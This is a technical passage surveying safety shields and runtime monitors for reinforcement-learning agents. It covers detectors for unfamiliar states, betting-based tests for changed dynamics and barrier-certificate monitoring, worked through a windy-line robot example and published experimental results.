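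Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on five Atari games, with expert labels for unsafe events such as crashing a car or running out of oxygen. The shield looked 30 steps ahead and allowed an action only if at least 99% of 512 simulated futures were safe. They compared it with the same agent without a shield and with a version that penalised violations instead. These are the violations over 10 million steps of training:

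| Game | No shield | Penalty | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

The shielded agent also matched or beat the unshielded agent's best score in four games and fell short in Enduro, with 2,367 against 2,369. But each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may explain the smaller differences. In Enduro, an agent with no world model and no shield had only 108,000 violations.

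The drop in violations is good evidence that the shield is useful, but the theorems do not explain it. Theorem 3 is about counting visits in a table, but the state of an Atari game is the console's 128 bytes of memory, which have far too many possible combinations to count. For the network, Goodall and Belardinelli prove only that the error in its predicted internal states is an upper limit on the error in the game's real states. Training reduces the internal-state error on recorded data, "in the hope that" the other results then apply. Nobody showed that this error falls to 0.09/30 = 0.003, the limit Theorem 2 sets for their experiment, even in the states the agent visited. Goodall and Belardinelli also say that there are few guarantees early in training, when the world model and the backup policy are both still poor.

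Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, extended the method to simulated vehicles with continuous states and actions. They replaced the total variation distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is easier to handle for common continuous models, and set its limit at ε²/(2n²). This limit implies a total variation distance of at most ε/(2n), the halved error that the 2023 argument required.

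The condition still has to hold in every state. The 2024 paper acknowledges that this may require sufficient exploration of the whole state space, though accuracy in the states relevant to safety might be enough. Its experiments again used 512 simulated futures. With the paper's settings, ε = 0.09 and δ = 0.01, that is enough only if the model is perfect, and the theorem for learned models requires about 1,300.

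### A shield limits its own data

In all of these systems, the data come from the shielded agent. When the shield replaces an action, the 2023 algorithm rightly stores the replacement and its result. If it paired the result with the rejected action instead, every blocked step right from cell 4 would be recorded with the outcome of a step left, and stepping right would seem to succeed 25% of the time. But storing only the replacement also means that a blocked action never produces a record.

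This can make the shield block an acceptable action permanently. For example, the robot's interval model blocks the step right from cell 4 after 300 visits to each pair, although the true risk is 0.1875, which is under the 20% limit. The robot still occasionally slips into cell 5 and steps back, so it could eventually learn the exact success rate of that step left, 0.75. The worst-case risk of going right would then fall from 0.2975 to 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.2125, which is still over the limit. To get below the limit, the robot would need more attempts to step right from cell 4, which the shield prevents.

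The agent may also keep proposing actions that the shield overrides. In the 2024 experiments, the unmodified method gave very uneven results, which Goodall and Belardinelli attribute to the agent and the shield competing for control. The agent heads for its goal through a hazard, the shield brakes, and the agent tries again because it has no information about the intervention. They added three kinds of penalty to the agent's training. One subtracts the predicted cost of violations from the reward, and the other two also reduce the credit for rewards that come with unsafe behaviour.

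Over five runs per setting, the shielded agents with penalties had between 9,354 and 13,937 violations on the easiest task, compared with 24,996 for an agent with penalties but no shield. They also earned slightly less reward. On the two harder tasks, violations again fell by roughly half, but the loss of reward was larger. In a run ten times as long, the simple penalty became unstable, while the other two penalties remained more stable. The penalties steer the agent away from the shield's boundary, but they rely on the same world model as the shield, so they do not correct that model in places the agent has not visited.

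Someone will eventually want to relax the shield so that the agent can do more. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) assumes that the safety-relevant part of the transition law is known, but suggests a loop for when it is not: make a better conservative estimate of the law, adjust the shield to it, improve the policy and repeat. Each relaxation lets the policy into states that the previous shield kept out of the data. The engineer who put the robot back whenever it slipped into cell 4 was in effect a strict shield, and once the engineer stops, the robot enters the cells that are missing from the recordings.

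The result depends on how the model treats missing data. With an interval model, the shield rejects untried steps and permits more only as data accumulate. In the later *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drop the assumption of a known transition law and compute the shield from a learned set of possible laws. Their guarantee holds with high confidence throughout training, and the shield becomes less restrictive as the model improves. The harm from covariate shift is then lost reward, as when the shield permanently blocks the robot's step.

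A neural world model, or a table that fills empty cells using values from others, produces a definite prediction even for states absent from its data. The shield may then allow a dangerous action that causes an accident. To prevent this, the system needs an indication that a prediction is not supported by data, such as the uncertainty estimate from the Gaussian processes in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026).

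## How can a system notice that its model has not seen a state?

A shield has to decide before the robot moves, when it has the current state and the proposed action but not the next state. It cannot yet compare the model's prediction with what happens, but it can check whether the recordings contain similar cases. A familiarity detector does this by taking a state and an action and returning a number for how well the data cover them. A transition monitor compares predicted next states with observed ones, so it works only after the step, which is too late if the robot has just gone over the edge.

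### Counting visits

In a tabular model, the obvious way to detect an unfamiliar state is to count the number of times N that the robot has tried each action there. The margin formula that Galesloot and colleagues use turns this count into an interval.

The earlier plan was to step left repeatedly from cell 4, with a 15% limit on risk over two steps. Suppose the robot has tried to step left N times from each of cells 4 and 5 and succeeded 75% of the time, and the accepted chance of error per transition is still 0.005. The worst-case risk is again the square of the highest slip probability in the interval.

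| Visits to each pair | Interval for success | Worst-case risk | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 | rejects |
| 12 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.56 | rejects |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.92 | 0.18 | rejects |
| 300 | 0.65 to 0.85 | 0.12 | accepts |
| 1,000 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.09 | accepts |
| 10,000 | 0.73 to 0.77 | 0.07 | accepts |

The shield starts to accept the plan at 159 visits. Brorholt and colleagues let their agent ignore the shield when it takes random exploratory actions, which are 5% of its steps, to keep collecting data on blocked actions.

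Counts are less useful for outcomes that have never occurred. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that no number of visits proves a transition impossible. If the robot never moved two cells at once in 300 attempts, the exact confidence interval they use still includes probabilities of up to 2% for that outcome.

Counting also works only if states recur. A robot that measures its position to the millimetre almost never returns to exactly the same state, so nearly every count is zero or one. The designer can group states into bins, but this assumes all states in a bin behave alike. In story A, the wind has always blown only in cells 4 and 5. If a bin joined cells 3 and 4, 300 visits to calm cell 3 would make windy cell 4 look well covered.

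### Distance to the nearest record

For continuous states, a detector can measure the distance from the current state and proposed action to the closest recorded pair, and raise a flag if that distance exceeds a threshold. A single matching record brings the distance to zero, so the distance doesn't show how many records are nearby. Averaging the distances to several of the nearest records, for example ten, partly corrects this.

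The bigger problem is choosing the distance. Suppose the state consists of the robot's position in metres and the wind speed in kilometres per second. A rise in the wind from zero to 10 metres per second changes the distance by only 0.01, as much as moving the robot one centimetre, so the change barely registers. An irrelevant variable can instead make familiar conditions look unfamiliar. If the state includes the date, every new day looks unfamiliar. Even with sensible units, cell 4 is as close to cell 3 as cell 3 is to cell 2, and in story A the wind starts exactly there.

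If the robot has a camera, designers usually measure distance in a neural network's internal representation, because distances between raw images mean little. But training mainly keeps features that help predict the recorded transitions. If the wind never blew during the recordings, nothing in training pushes the network to encode a windsock in the corner of the image, and the network may map a calm scene and a windy one to the same point.

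Predicting several steps ahead adds another source of error. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found that the states its world models predicted drifted toward the training data and away from the real trajectories, although it did not establish the full pattern it had specified in advance. A detector that measured the distance between such predicted states and the training data could classify them as familiar while the real system was approaching a state the model had not seen.

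### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of models that make the same kind of prediction. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) popularized ensembles of neural networks. The networks have the same architecture but start from different random weights and see the data in a different order. The system averages their predictions and measures how far each one is from the average. Training should make the predictions agree where data are plentiful, but they should still differ elsewhere.

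The 2016 paper tested an ensemble trained on handwritten digits with images of letters. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Members can therefore agree on a new case just because it resembles an old one in the features they use.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) notes that ensemble disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs. Disagreement can stay low when the members share an error. Suppose each member estimates a single success rate for the whole line from its own random resample of 300 calm attempts in cells 1 to 3. The estimates scatter around 0.75 with a standard deviation of about 0.025, which is the same in cell 5 as in cell 2. In story A the true rate in cell 5 is 0.55, about eight standard deviations lower.

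Neural networks can underestimate their errors on unfamiliar inputs, even when several are combined in an ensemble. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently trained networks for graph data converged to very similar functions. They kept agreeing under covariate shift while their errors grew, and the ensemble improved on a single network's likelihood score by less than 3%. *Deeply Uncertain* (2020) tested ensembles and two other methods on inputs at increasing distances from the training data, and all three underestimated their errors when the inputs were far enough away.

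*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why disagreement among ensemble members can misstate uncertainty. In a linear model, the data may not determine the weights in some input directions. Training leaves those weights at their random starting values, so the members disagree by an amount that depends on the scale α of those values. The correct variance depends on the scale τ of the prior, the range of weights considered plausible before seeing data. The ensemble's variance in those directions is therefore (α/τ)² times the correct variance. Doubling α, which people choose to make training work well, quadruples the ensemble's variance even though the data are the same. Where the training objective does determine the prediction, disagreement can fall below the true uncertainty.

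Near the training data, disagreement still helps somewhat to predict the size of the prediction error. In *The Intervention Gap*, the rank correlation between the two was 0.678 for the kind of situation the task policy produces, but only 0.027, or practically zero, for random situations. An equally weighted combination of disagreement and a score for closeness to the training data ranked the errors better than disagreement alone.

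### The variance of a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function itself as random. The designer chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated, and the model then computes a mean and a variance for any new input x. The variance is

k(x,x) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

where k(x,x) is the variance before any data, the vector k holds the kernel values between x and each recorded input, the matrix K holds those between the recorded inputs, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the noise variance.

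A Gaussian process's variance at x depends on both how far away the records are and how many are nearby. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) proves an upper limit on this variance that depends on the number of records near x. The kernel's length scale l, the distance over which the function can change noticeably, determines which records count as near. With the most common kernel, the squared exponential, a starting variance of 1, no noise and a single record at distance d from x, the variance is 1 − exp(−d²/l²).

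Suppose that record is in cell 3 and the robot is in cell 5, so d = 2. With a length scale of one cell, the variance is 0.98, so the record provides almost no information about cell 5. With a length scale of 20 cells, the variance is 0.01, so the model's prediction for cell 5 has almost no uncertainty. The usual choice of l is the value that makes the recordings most likely. If a step left succeeds equally often in cells 1, 2 and 3, this favours a long length scale, so the fitting procedure can repeat the designer's mistake in story A. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) addresses this by widening the error bounds to account for unknown length scales.

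### A shield built on Gaussian processes

Goodall and Belardinelli's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses this variance to decide when to hand over to a backup policy. It fits one Gaussian process per state variable. Each process takes the state and action as input and predicts the change in its variable over one step.

Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took the action and the backup policy then controlled the system for the next N steps, 20 by default. Each step's prediction is the input to the next, so uncertainty carries forward. The shield approximates each predicted state by a Gaussian distribution and draws an ellipsoid around it with a radius of 3.82 standard deviations. It allows the action if all the ellipsoids lie inside the safe region and the last one lies inside the invariant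 set, a region where the backup policy can keep the system indefinitely. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

One of the test tasks is to balance a pole on a cart without letting it lean more than 0.2095 radians. If the predicted lean is 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the ellipsoid reaches 0.188 and passes this check. With a standard deviation of 0.02, it reaches 0.226, so the backup policy takes over even though the predicted lean is the same. The method has no separate threshold for familiarity, so an unfamiliar action can still pass if its predicted state is far from any boundary.

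The shield allows a risk of 0.0001 per step, which adds up to at most 2% over 200 steps and 10% over 1,000. The results table lists these bounds, although its caption gives the risk per step as 0.00001. The theorem behind the bounds assumes that the system starts in the invariant set and that the backup policy keeps it there. It also assumes smooth dynamics, predicted states that are close to Gaussian, and a calibrated model, meaning that with high probability the prediction error stays within a fixed multiple of the predicted variance.

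Some of this is optimistic. The radius comes from the one-dimensional normal distribution, but the pole task has four state variables, and a four-dimensional ellipsoid of that radius leaves out about 0.6% of the probability, not 0.01%. The 0.01% figure is right for a single flat boundary at a single step, but the proof relies on the whole ellipsoid. When Goodall and Belardinelli tested the Gaussian assumption, the predictions in the obstacle-avoidance tasks failed the skewness test at each of the last nine steps, though with 5,000 samples even slight skewness is enough to fail. The agent also has to learn the dynamics, but the backup policies for the pole and the hopping robot come from linear approximations of the simulators' own dynamics.

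The experiments covered ten simulated tasks with five runs each. At the end of training, the shielded agent was safe in every evaluation on all ten. These are four of the results, with the average return first and the share of safe runs in brackets:

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | DMPS | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second pole task | 30.7 (100%) | 65.1 (100%) | 152.0 (98%) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 (100%) | 81.2 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) |
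| Second obstacle task | 22.9 (100%) | 20.2 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) |
| Hopper | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (97.6%) |

DMPS is a shield that has the exact dynamics, and it ran without noise or disturbances. CPO has no model and limits violations only on average. Matching DMPS without knowing the exact dynamics is a good result, although the difference on the obstacle task is well within the variation between runs.

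The shielded agent violated the safety constraints early in training, while the model was still poorly calibrated. The familiarity detector failed when the system most needed it because the length scales and noise level come from the same small dataset as the predictions. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never acted. The perfect score there came from the backup policy, which kept the robot upright and collected the reward for not falling.

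### Well-sampled and wrong

In story B, the wind rose yesterday along the whole line. Suppose the calm recordings had covered every cell, with 10,000 attempts to step left from each. The robot is in cell 4 and proposes to step left. The visit count is 10,000, the distance to the nearest record is zero, the ensemble members agree, and the Gaussian process's variance is close to its minimum. But the step now succeeds 55% of the time, down from 75%, and the plan's true risk is 0.20, while the shield calculates a worst case of 0.07.

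Better versions of these detectors would not help, because each one computes its number from the old data, the current state and the proposed action, and the wind has changed none of them. With the length scale and noise level fixed, the Gaussian process's variance does not depend on the recorded outcomes, so it would be the same if every recorded success had been a slip.

More data from before the change make the shield less safe. With 12 calm visits per pair, the interval still contains 0.55 and the shield rejects the plan. With 75 or more, the interval excludes today's true value, and with 159 or more, the shield accepts a plan that is over the limit.

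Large counts also slow the correction if the system adds new records to the old ones. Starting from 300 calm visits per pair, about 100 windy attempts from each of the two cells would typically bring the worst-case risk back above 15%. Starting from 10,000 calm visits per pair, it takes about 17,000 windy attempts from each cell. The interval keeps narrowing as the count grows, and after those 17,000 attempts it still doesn't contain 0.55.

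Refitting a Gaussian process to data collected in wind could raise its estimated noise and therefore its variance, but only after the shield has allowed the steps that produced the data. Switching to the backup policy may also be unsafe, because Goodall and Belardinelli compute the invariant set for disturbances up to a known size, and a stronger wind could push the system out of it.

The wind eventually changes which cells the robot visits. A test on the whole stream of inputs, such as a conformal martingale, could detect this change, but a new policy can cause the same one.

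## How can a system notice that the transition law has changed?

A change in the transition law appears only in the outcome of an action, so a test for it needs to include the next state. The test must also account for the state and action, because a new policy alone can change how often each transition appears in the records. It therefore compares the share of slips among attempts at the same move with the share the model predicts.

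A transition monitor makes this comparison after every step and needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. A single slip is weak evidence of a change, since the model predicts a slip on a quarter of all steps. Repeating an ordinary significance test at the 5% level after every step doesn't work either, because with enough repetitions a false alarm becomes almost certain.

### Betting against the model

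Kurečka and colleagues solve this problem with bets. Their null hypothesis is the interval model, which on the line gives every intended move a success probability between 0.65 and 0.85. The environment is consistent with this model if the true probabilities lie inside the intervals after every possible history. The probabilities can change over time, so a breeze that varies the success rate between 0.65 and 0.85 is still consistent with the model.

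An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes all of it on every step. Once the state and action are known, but before the next state is, the bettor names a payoff e(s') for each possible next state s'. The step then multiplies the wealth by the payoff for the state the robot actually reaches. The bet is fair if

Σ p(s') · e(s') ≤ 1, summed over all next states s'

for every set of probabilities p that the intervals allow. In the paper's example, a bet on a step right pays 1.1 if the robot moves right and 0.4 if it slips. The expected payoff is highest at a success rate of 0.85, where it is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the bet is fair.

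After t steps, the wealth W_t is the product of the t payoffs. The monitor raises an alarm when W_t reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted probability of a false alarm. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20.

The false-alarm bound comes from Ville's inequality. If the environment is consistent with the model, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the monitor runs, because fair bets can't raise the expected wealth above 1, even for a bettor who chooses when to stop. For example, if α is 0.05, the threshold is 20. If a bettor who stops at 20 had a 6% chance of getting there, the expected wealth would be at least 0.06 × 20 = 1.2, which is impossible.

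### How long the alarm takes

In the wind, a step right succeeds with probability 0.95, and the expected payoff of the bet rises to 1.065. The expected payoff is a poor guide to speed, however. A bet that pays 1/0.85 for a success and nothing for a slip has a higher one, about 1.12, but it loses everything at the first slip. Since the payoffs multiply, the useful quantity is the average growth of the logarithm of the wealth:

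0.95 × ln 1.1 + 0.05 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.045 per step

The threshold is ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so the alarm goes off after roughly 67 attempts to step right. Even if every attempt succeeded, it would take 32 attempts. The best fair bet for this wind multiplies the stake by 0.95/0.85 after a success and by 0.05/0.15 after a slip, and with it the alarm would still take about 59 attempts.

But a robot in cell 4 is two steps from the drop. If it tries to step right twice in this wind and no shield stops it, it falls with probability 0.95² = 0.90. It would fall many times before the monitor had recorded 67 attempts.

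The shield relies on steps to the left, and evidence about them accumulates even more slowly. Suppose the robot starts in cell 4 and always steps left, and an engineer returns it to cell 4 after each fall. Suppose also that the monitor is given the true success rate and uses the best fair bet for it.

| True success rate of a step left | Risk of two slips in a row | Average steps until a fall | Approximate steps until an alarm |
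|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 644 | no alarm |
| 0.62 | 0.14 | 69 | 1,500 |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 53 | 560 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 30 | 140 |
| 0.40 | 0.36 | 8 | 23 |

At 0.55, the robot falls about five times before the alarm. Smaller changes take longer to detect, and halving the distance between the true rate and the interval roughly quadruples the delay.

A better test couldn't remove this delay. Under the interval model, two slips in a row can have a probability of up to 0.35² = 0.1225, so a monitor that always raised an alarm after two slips at the start would break its 5% limit on false alarms. Three slips in a row have a probability of at most 0.043, so a monitor could raise an alarm after those, but that would leave almost none of its 5% for any other pattern. Kurečka and colleagues also prove that, for interval models, every monitor with a valid false-alarm bound has a betting counterpart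 that raises its alarm no later on any run.

A designer therefore can't rely on this monitor alone to keep the robot from falling. It can reveal that the shield's guarantee no longer holds, but the robot may fall before the alarm goes off. The monitor is more useful if the robot can gather evidence where a slip does no harm. In story B, the wind rose along the whole line, so attempts far from the drop also provide evidence. In story A, the wind blows only beside the drop, so the robot has to gather all the evidence there.

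The 67 attempts also assume that the wind is already blowing when monitoring starts. In calm air, the same bet loses about 15% of the bettor's wealth per attempt. After 100 calm attempts the bettor has almost nothing left, and the alarm then takes about 420 windy attempts to go off.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by holding part of the starting wealth in reserve and using it to open new accounts at regular intervals. In one version, account j receives a share of 6/(π²j²). If the monitor opens an account every ten attempts, the one that opens as the wind rises receives about 0.5% of the total and reaches the threshold after about 185 attempts. Ville's inequality still applies because the total wealth starts at 1 and none is added later.

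*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives a general method for detecting changes that begin at an unknown time, with explicit upper bounds on the worst average delay. The detector's bets can come from any betting monitor.

### What an alarm means

An alarm means that the observed steps would be very unlikely under any transition law inside the intervals. Either a rare coincidence has occurred, or a true transition probability lies outside its interval in some state the robot visited.

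If the intervals come from recordings with an accepted error of δ = 0.1, as in the earlier example, there is up to a 10% chance that at least one of them was wrong from the start. With the monitor's 5% added, the probability that an unchanged environment ever sets off the alarm is at most 15%.

The agent can change its policy in any way and at any time without affecting the false-alarm bound, provided the intervals are correct wherever it goes. The bound holds because each bet is fair given the current state and action, however the agent chose that action. The policy does affect the speed of detection, since a robot that never steps right gathers no evidence about the effect of stepping right.

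If the intervals are wrong in places the recordings didn't cover, a new policy can trigger an alarm even though the environment hasn't changed. This happens in story A, where the designer reused the calm cells' interval for the cells beside the drop. Once the robot starts to work there, the wealth grows as it would in a new wind, and the alarm comes after about 140 attempts.

An interval from 0 to 1 has the opposite effect. It allows any outcome to have probability 1, so a fair bet can't pay more than 1 for any of them, and the bettor's wealth can never grow. If the designer had used such intervals for cells 4 and 5, steps taken there would never have triggered an alarm, and the shield would have rejected the plan to work there. Galesloot and colleagues keep the lower end of their intervals slightly above 0, which makes little difference. With a lower end of 0.001 and two possible outcomes,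 the highest fair payoff is about 1.001, so an alarm would take about 3,000 steps even if the bettor guessed every outcome correctly.

The monitor is also designed to ignore changes that stay inside the intervals. If the success rate of a step left falls from 0.75 to 0.66, no fair bet has an expected payoff above 1. The risk of two slips in a row rises from 0.0625 to 0.116, but the shield's guarantee still holds because it already allows for a worst case of 0.1225.

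This is true only of a shield that assumes the worst values in the intervals. Brorholt and colleagues also test an optimistic shield, which assumes the best values to let the agent explore more. With a limit of 10% over two steps, an optimistic shield on the line would calculate a risk of 0.15² = 0.0225 and accept the plan to keep stepping left from cell 4. The same fall to 0.66 would push the true risk over the limit without setting off the alarm.

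An alarm also doesn't necessarily mean that the risk exceeds the limit. At a success rate of 0.62, the true probability is outside the interval, but the risk of two slips is 0.144, still under the 15% limit. It is more serious when the risk exceeds the limit and there is no alarm. At a success rate of 0.60, the risk is over the limit, but the monitor would typically need more than 500 steps to raise an alarm. A few hundred steps without an alarm are therefore weak evidence that the plan is still safe.

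### Sharing evidence between cells

Nobody knows the right bet in advance, so the monitor has to learn it from the same steps it is testing. Kurečka and colleagues start with a guess about the true probabilities and find the closest probabilities that the intervals allow. The bet pays the ratio of the two, which makes it fair. If the guess lies inside the intervals, the ratio is 1 for every outcome, and the bettor loses nothing.

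The learning speed depends on which steps the monitor treats as similar. The paper compares several designs on a windy line of 13 cells, with a robot that chooses left 90% of the time. These are the approximate numbers of steps until an alarm at α = 0.05:

| What the monitor uses | Steps until an alarm |
|---|---|
| The true probabilities, known in advance | 130 |
| The predicted probabilities and the cell's position | 350 |
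| A score for how well each prediction fits | 1,200 |
| Separate estimates for every cell and action | 2,100 |

A monitor that estimates transitions separately for each cell has to relearn the effect of the same wind in every cell. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (2026) presents a test of this kind. The test's expected detection time is provably optimal, but only in the limit. It needs many visits to each state before its estimates are precise enough, and a robot that rarely returns to the same cell may never make that many.

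*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) introduces the score-based design. After each step, the monitor scores the model's prediction against the outcome. One option is the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened. A lower score means a better prediction. If the model predicts a 75% chance of success, a success scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 and a slip scores 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125.

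Pooling the scores from all steps speeds up learning, but it can hide a change completely. In calm air, the average score on the line is 0.375. In the wind, it falls to 0.175 for steps to the right, which now succeed more often, and rises to 0.575 for steps to the left. A robot that chooses each direction half the time still averages 0.375. Kurečka and colleagues point out that no bet based only on the pooled scores can detect this wind.

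This criticism applies to a use that Henzinger and colleagues didn't intend. Their monitor computes an interval that, with high probability, contains the model's average score at all times. It doesn't test whether the model is right. They also describe a weighted version that counts some predictions more than others. If a designer gave weight only to steps left, the rise to 0.575 would be visible, but they would have to know beforehand which steps matter.

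Kurečka and colleagues designed a mixture of linear monitors, which describes each possible next state by a few features, such as its predicted probability and its coordinates. A single parameter can then represent the robot moving right more often than the model predicts in every cell. The program runs 300 bettors with different random parameters and averages their wealth. The average of fair bets is also fair, and the most successful bettors soon dominate it.

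They tested it on 925 combinations of environment, error and model type, using 23 environments. Eighteen were standard Markov chains, such as models of communication protocols, for which they distorted the model's probabilities in nine ways. The other five were windy gridworlds whose models left out the wind. They ran each combination 300 times for 10,000 steps. In each of the 148 combinations where the environment was consistent with the model, fewer than 5% of runs had a false alarm.

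For the remaining combinations, the miss rates cover only runs in which an ideal monitor that knew the true probabilities raised an alarm. The mixture missed 5.0% of these runs, compared with 15.8% for a score-based monitor and 21.5% for one with separate estimates. About a tenth of all runs with a real mismatch are excluded because even the ideal monitor raised no alarm in them.

In the gridworlds, the mixture detected the change in nearly twice as many runs with coordinates as without them. With coordinates, it also detected the change in 3.0 times as many runs as the score-based monitor and 5.6 times as many as the monitor with separate estimates. But the wind in these tests blew in one direction across the whole grid, which is the kind of change that coordinates describe well. Coordinates would be less suitable features for a wind confined to two cells, as in story A.

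### Monitoring a certificate instead of a model

Some systems have no table of transition probabilities to test. Their safety argument may instead rest on a barrier certificate, a function B that assigns a nonnegative number to every state. B must be at least 1 in every unsafe state and must not rise on average from one step to the next while the system is safe. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from a state x is then at most B(x), because a nonnegative quantity that does not rise on average is unlikely to grow far above its starting value.

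Suppose the robot always tries to step left on a line that continues forever to the left. Let B be (1/3)^k, where k is the number of cells to the drop. A successful step divides B by 3 and a slip multiplies it by 3. In calm air, the average factor is 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 3 = 1, so the certificate is valid, and a robot in cell 4 has at most a 1/9 chance of ever falling. In the wind, the average factor is 0.55 × 1/3 + 0.45 × 3 = 1.53, so the certificate is invalid, and the true chance of falling from cell 4 is (0.45/0.55)² = 0.67.

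*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that bets on rises in B. Each step multiplies the wealth by 1 + λΔB, where ΔB is the change in B, and the monitor sets λ from recent changes. The simplest choice of λ makes the wealth equal to the current B divided by its starting value. With that choice, if a robot on the line started in cell 4 and fell, the wealth would be only 9 at the fall, well short of the 20 needed for an alarm. Setting λ from recent changes makes the monitor less dependent on the starting state.

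This test conditions on the state but not on the action, because the certificate covers the policy and the environment together. If the robot began to step right in calm air, the average factor would be 0.25 × 1/3 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.33, and the monitor could raise an alarm even though the transition law had not changed. The test checks the safety argument more directly than a transition monitor does, but its alarms are less useful for identifying the cause.

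Two of the simulated systems show that an alarm indicates little about its cause or the risk of an unsafe run. In the first, Cao and colleagues added a disturbance from step 100 onward that made a valid certificate invalid. In the second, the environment never changed, but training on samples had produced a faulty certificate. The alarm rates were almost the same, at 47.3% and 46.7% of runs. No run of the first system became unsafe, while 42.9% of runs of the second did. Stopping the second system at the alarm reduced this to 22.7%, so about half of the unsafe runs became unsafe before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

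Cao and colleagues also tested a robot arm whose neural network turns camera images and instructions into movements. They added faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without a stop, and in 19 when it was stopped at the alarm. In many of those 19, it left within 35 to 39 steps. For these tests, they lowered the alarm threshold early in each run, which raised the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27% per run. With the usual constant threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs.

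Giacobbe and colleagues monitor a wider family of certificates that includes barrier certificates, and give more weight to past observations from states near the current one. This helps when a certificate fails in only part of the state space. Across 18 settings of three control systems, the monitor raised an alarm in 83.8% of runs with this weighting, compared with 29.7% when it weighted all observations equally.

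Small changes were hard to detect even when they affected every step. When Giacobbe and colleagues weakened one controller's input by 20%, all their monitors detected the change in all 50 runs, after a median of 1,349 to 2,264 observations, depending on the monitor. When they weakened it by 5%, no monitor detected the change in more than 19 of the 50 runs.

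## Can a running system tell which of the two has happened?

A transition monitor can't tell story A, where the wind has always blown beside the drop, from story B, where the wind rose yesterday along the whole line. In both stories, the monitor raises an alarm after about 140 attempts to step left beside the drop. The size of the prediction errors doesn't help either, because it depends only on the predicted and true success rates there, which are the same in both stories.

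### Detectors based on prediction error

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) built a detector based on this kind of error in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. They trained an ensemble of five networks on 50 runs of a fully trained agent. At each step, every network generates 200 predictions of the next state, and the detector's score is the distance from the actual next state to the nearest prediction.

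They then disturbed four simulated robots partway through a run, for example by changing their mass, pushing them with a constant force or distorting their commands. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a random disturbed step gets a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was between 0.85 and 0.96 for severe disturbances and close to 0.5 for disturbances of about 1%, though those hardly affected the agent's reward.

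The same detector also reacted to faulty sensors, which Haider and colleagues class as covariate shift. Its average AUC on seven tasks was between 0.85 and 1.00. A high score could therefore mean a heavier robot or a noisy sensor. The experiments don't include an improving policy, because the agent was fixed before the detector's training began.

Adding a familiarity detector isn't enough to distinguish covariate shift from a dynamics change, because a dynamics change can also push a robot into unfamiliar states. One rival detector measured only the distance from the current state to the nearest recorded ones. On a simulated running robot, it detected the severe disturbances almost as well as the prediction errors did, with an AUC of 0.92 against 0.93. On a cart balancing a pole, the agent corrected for the disturbances and stayed in familiar states, and the detector's AUC fell to 0.49.

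Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a large prediction error may only mean that a step is hard to predict. They tried to cancel out this difficulty by training one model to predict the next state and another to reconstruct the previous one. An inherently hard step should be hard to predict in both directions, so their detector uses the difference between the two likelihoods. Its average AUC across six environments was 0.958, compared with 0.917 for Haider and colleagues' detector. But a version that used only the forward model did about as well, so the reverse model apparently did nothing to resolve the ambiguity. Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler, forward-only version.

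The main comparison covers four faults: sensor noise, missing sensor readings, a sudden jump in the recorded states and a stuck actuator. The first three alter the recordings after the run, and only the stuck actuator affects the robot while it moves. All the policies were frozen here too.

A model's errors depend on the phase of the run, so they often grow even when nothing is wrong. If an evaluator compares late scores with early ones, this growth looks like a detected anomaly. Compared this way, eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to find an anomaly in runs that had none. Mittag and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each score with the score at the same moment of an undisturbed twin run, which is possible in a simulator but not on a real robot.

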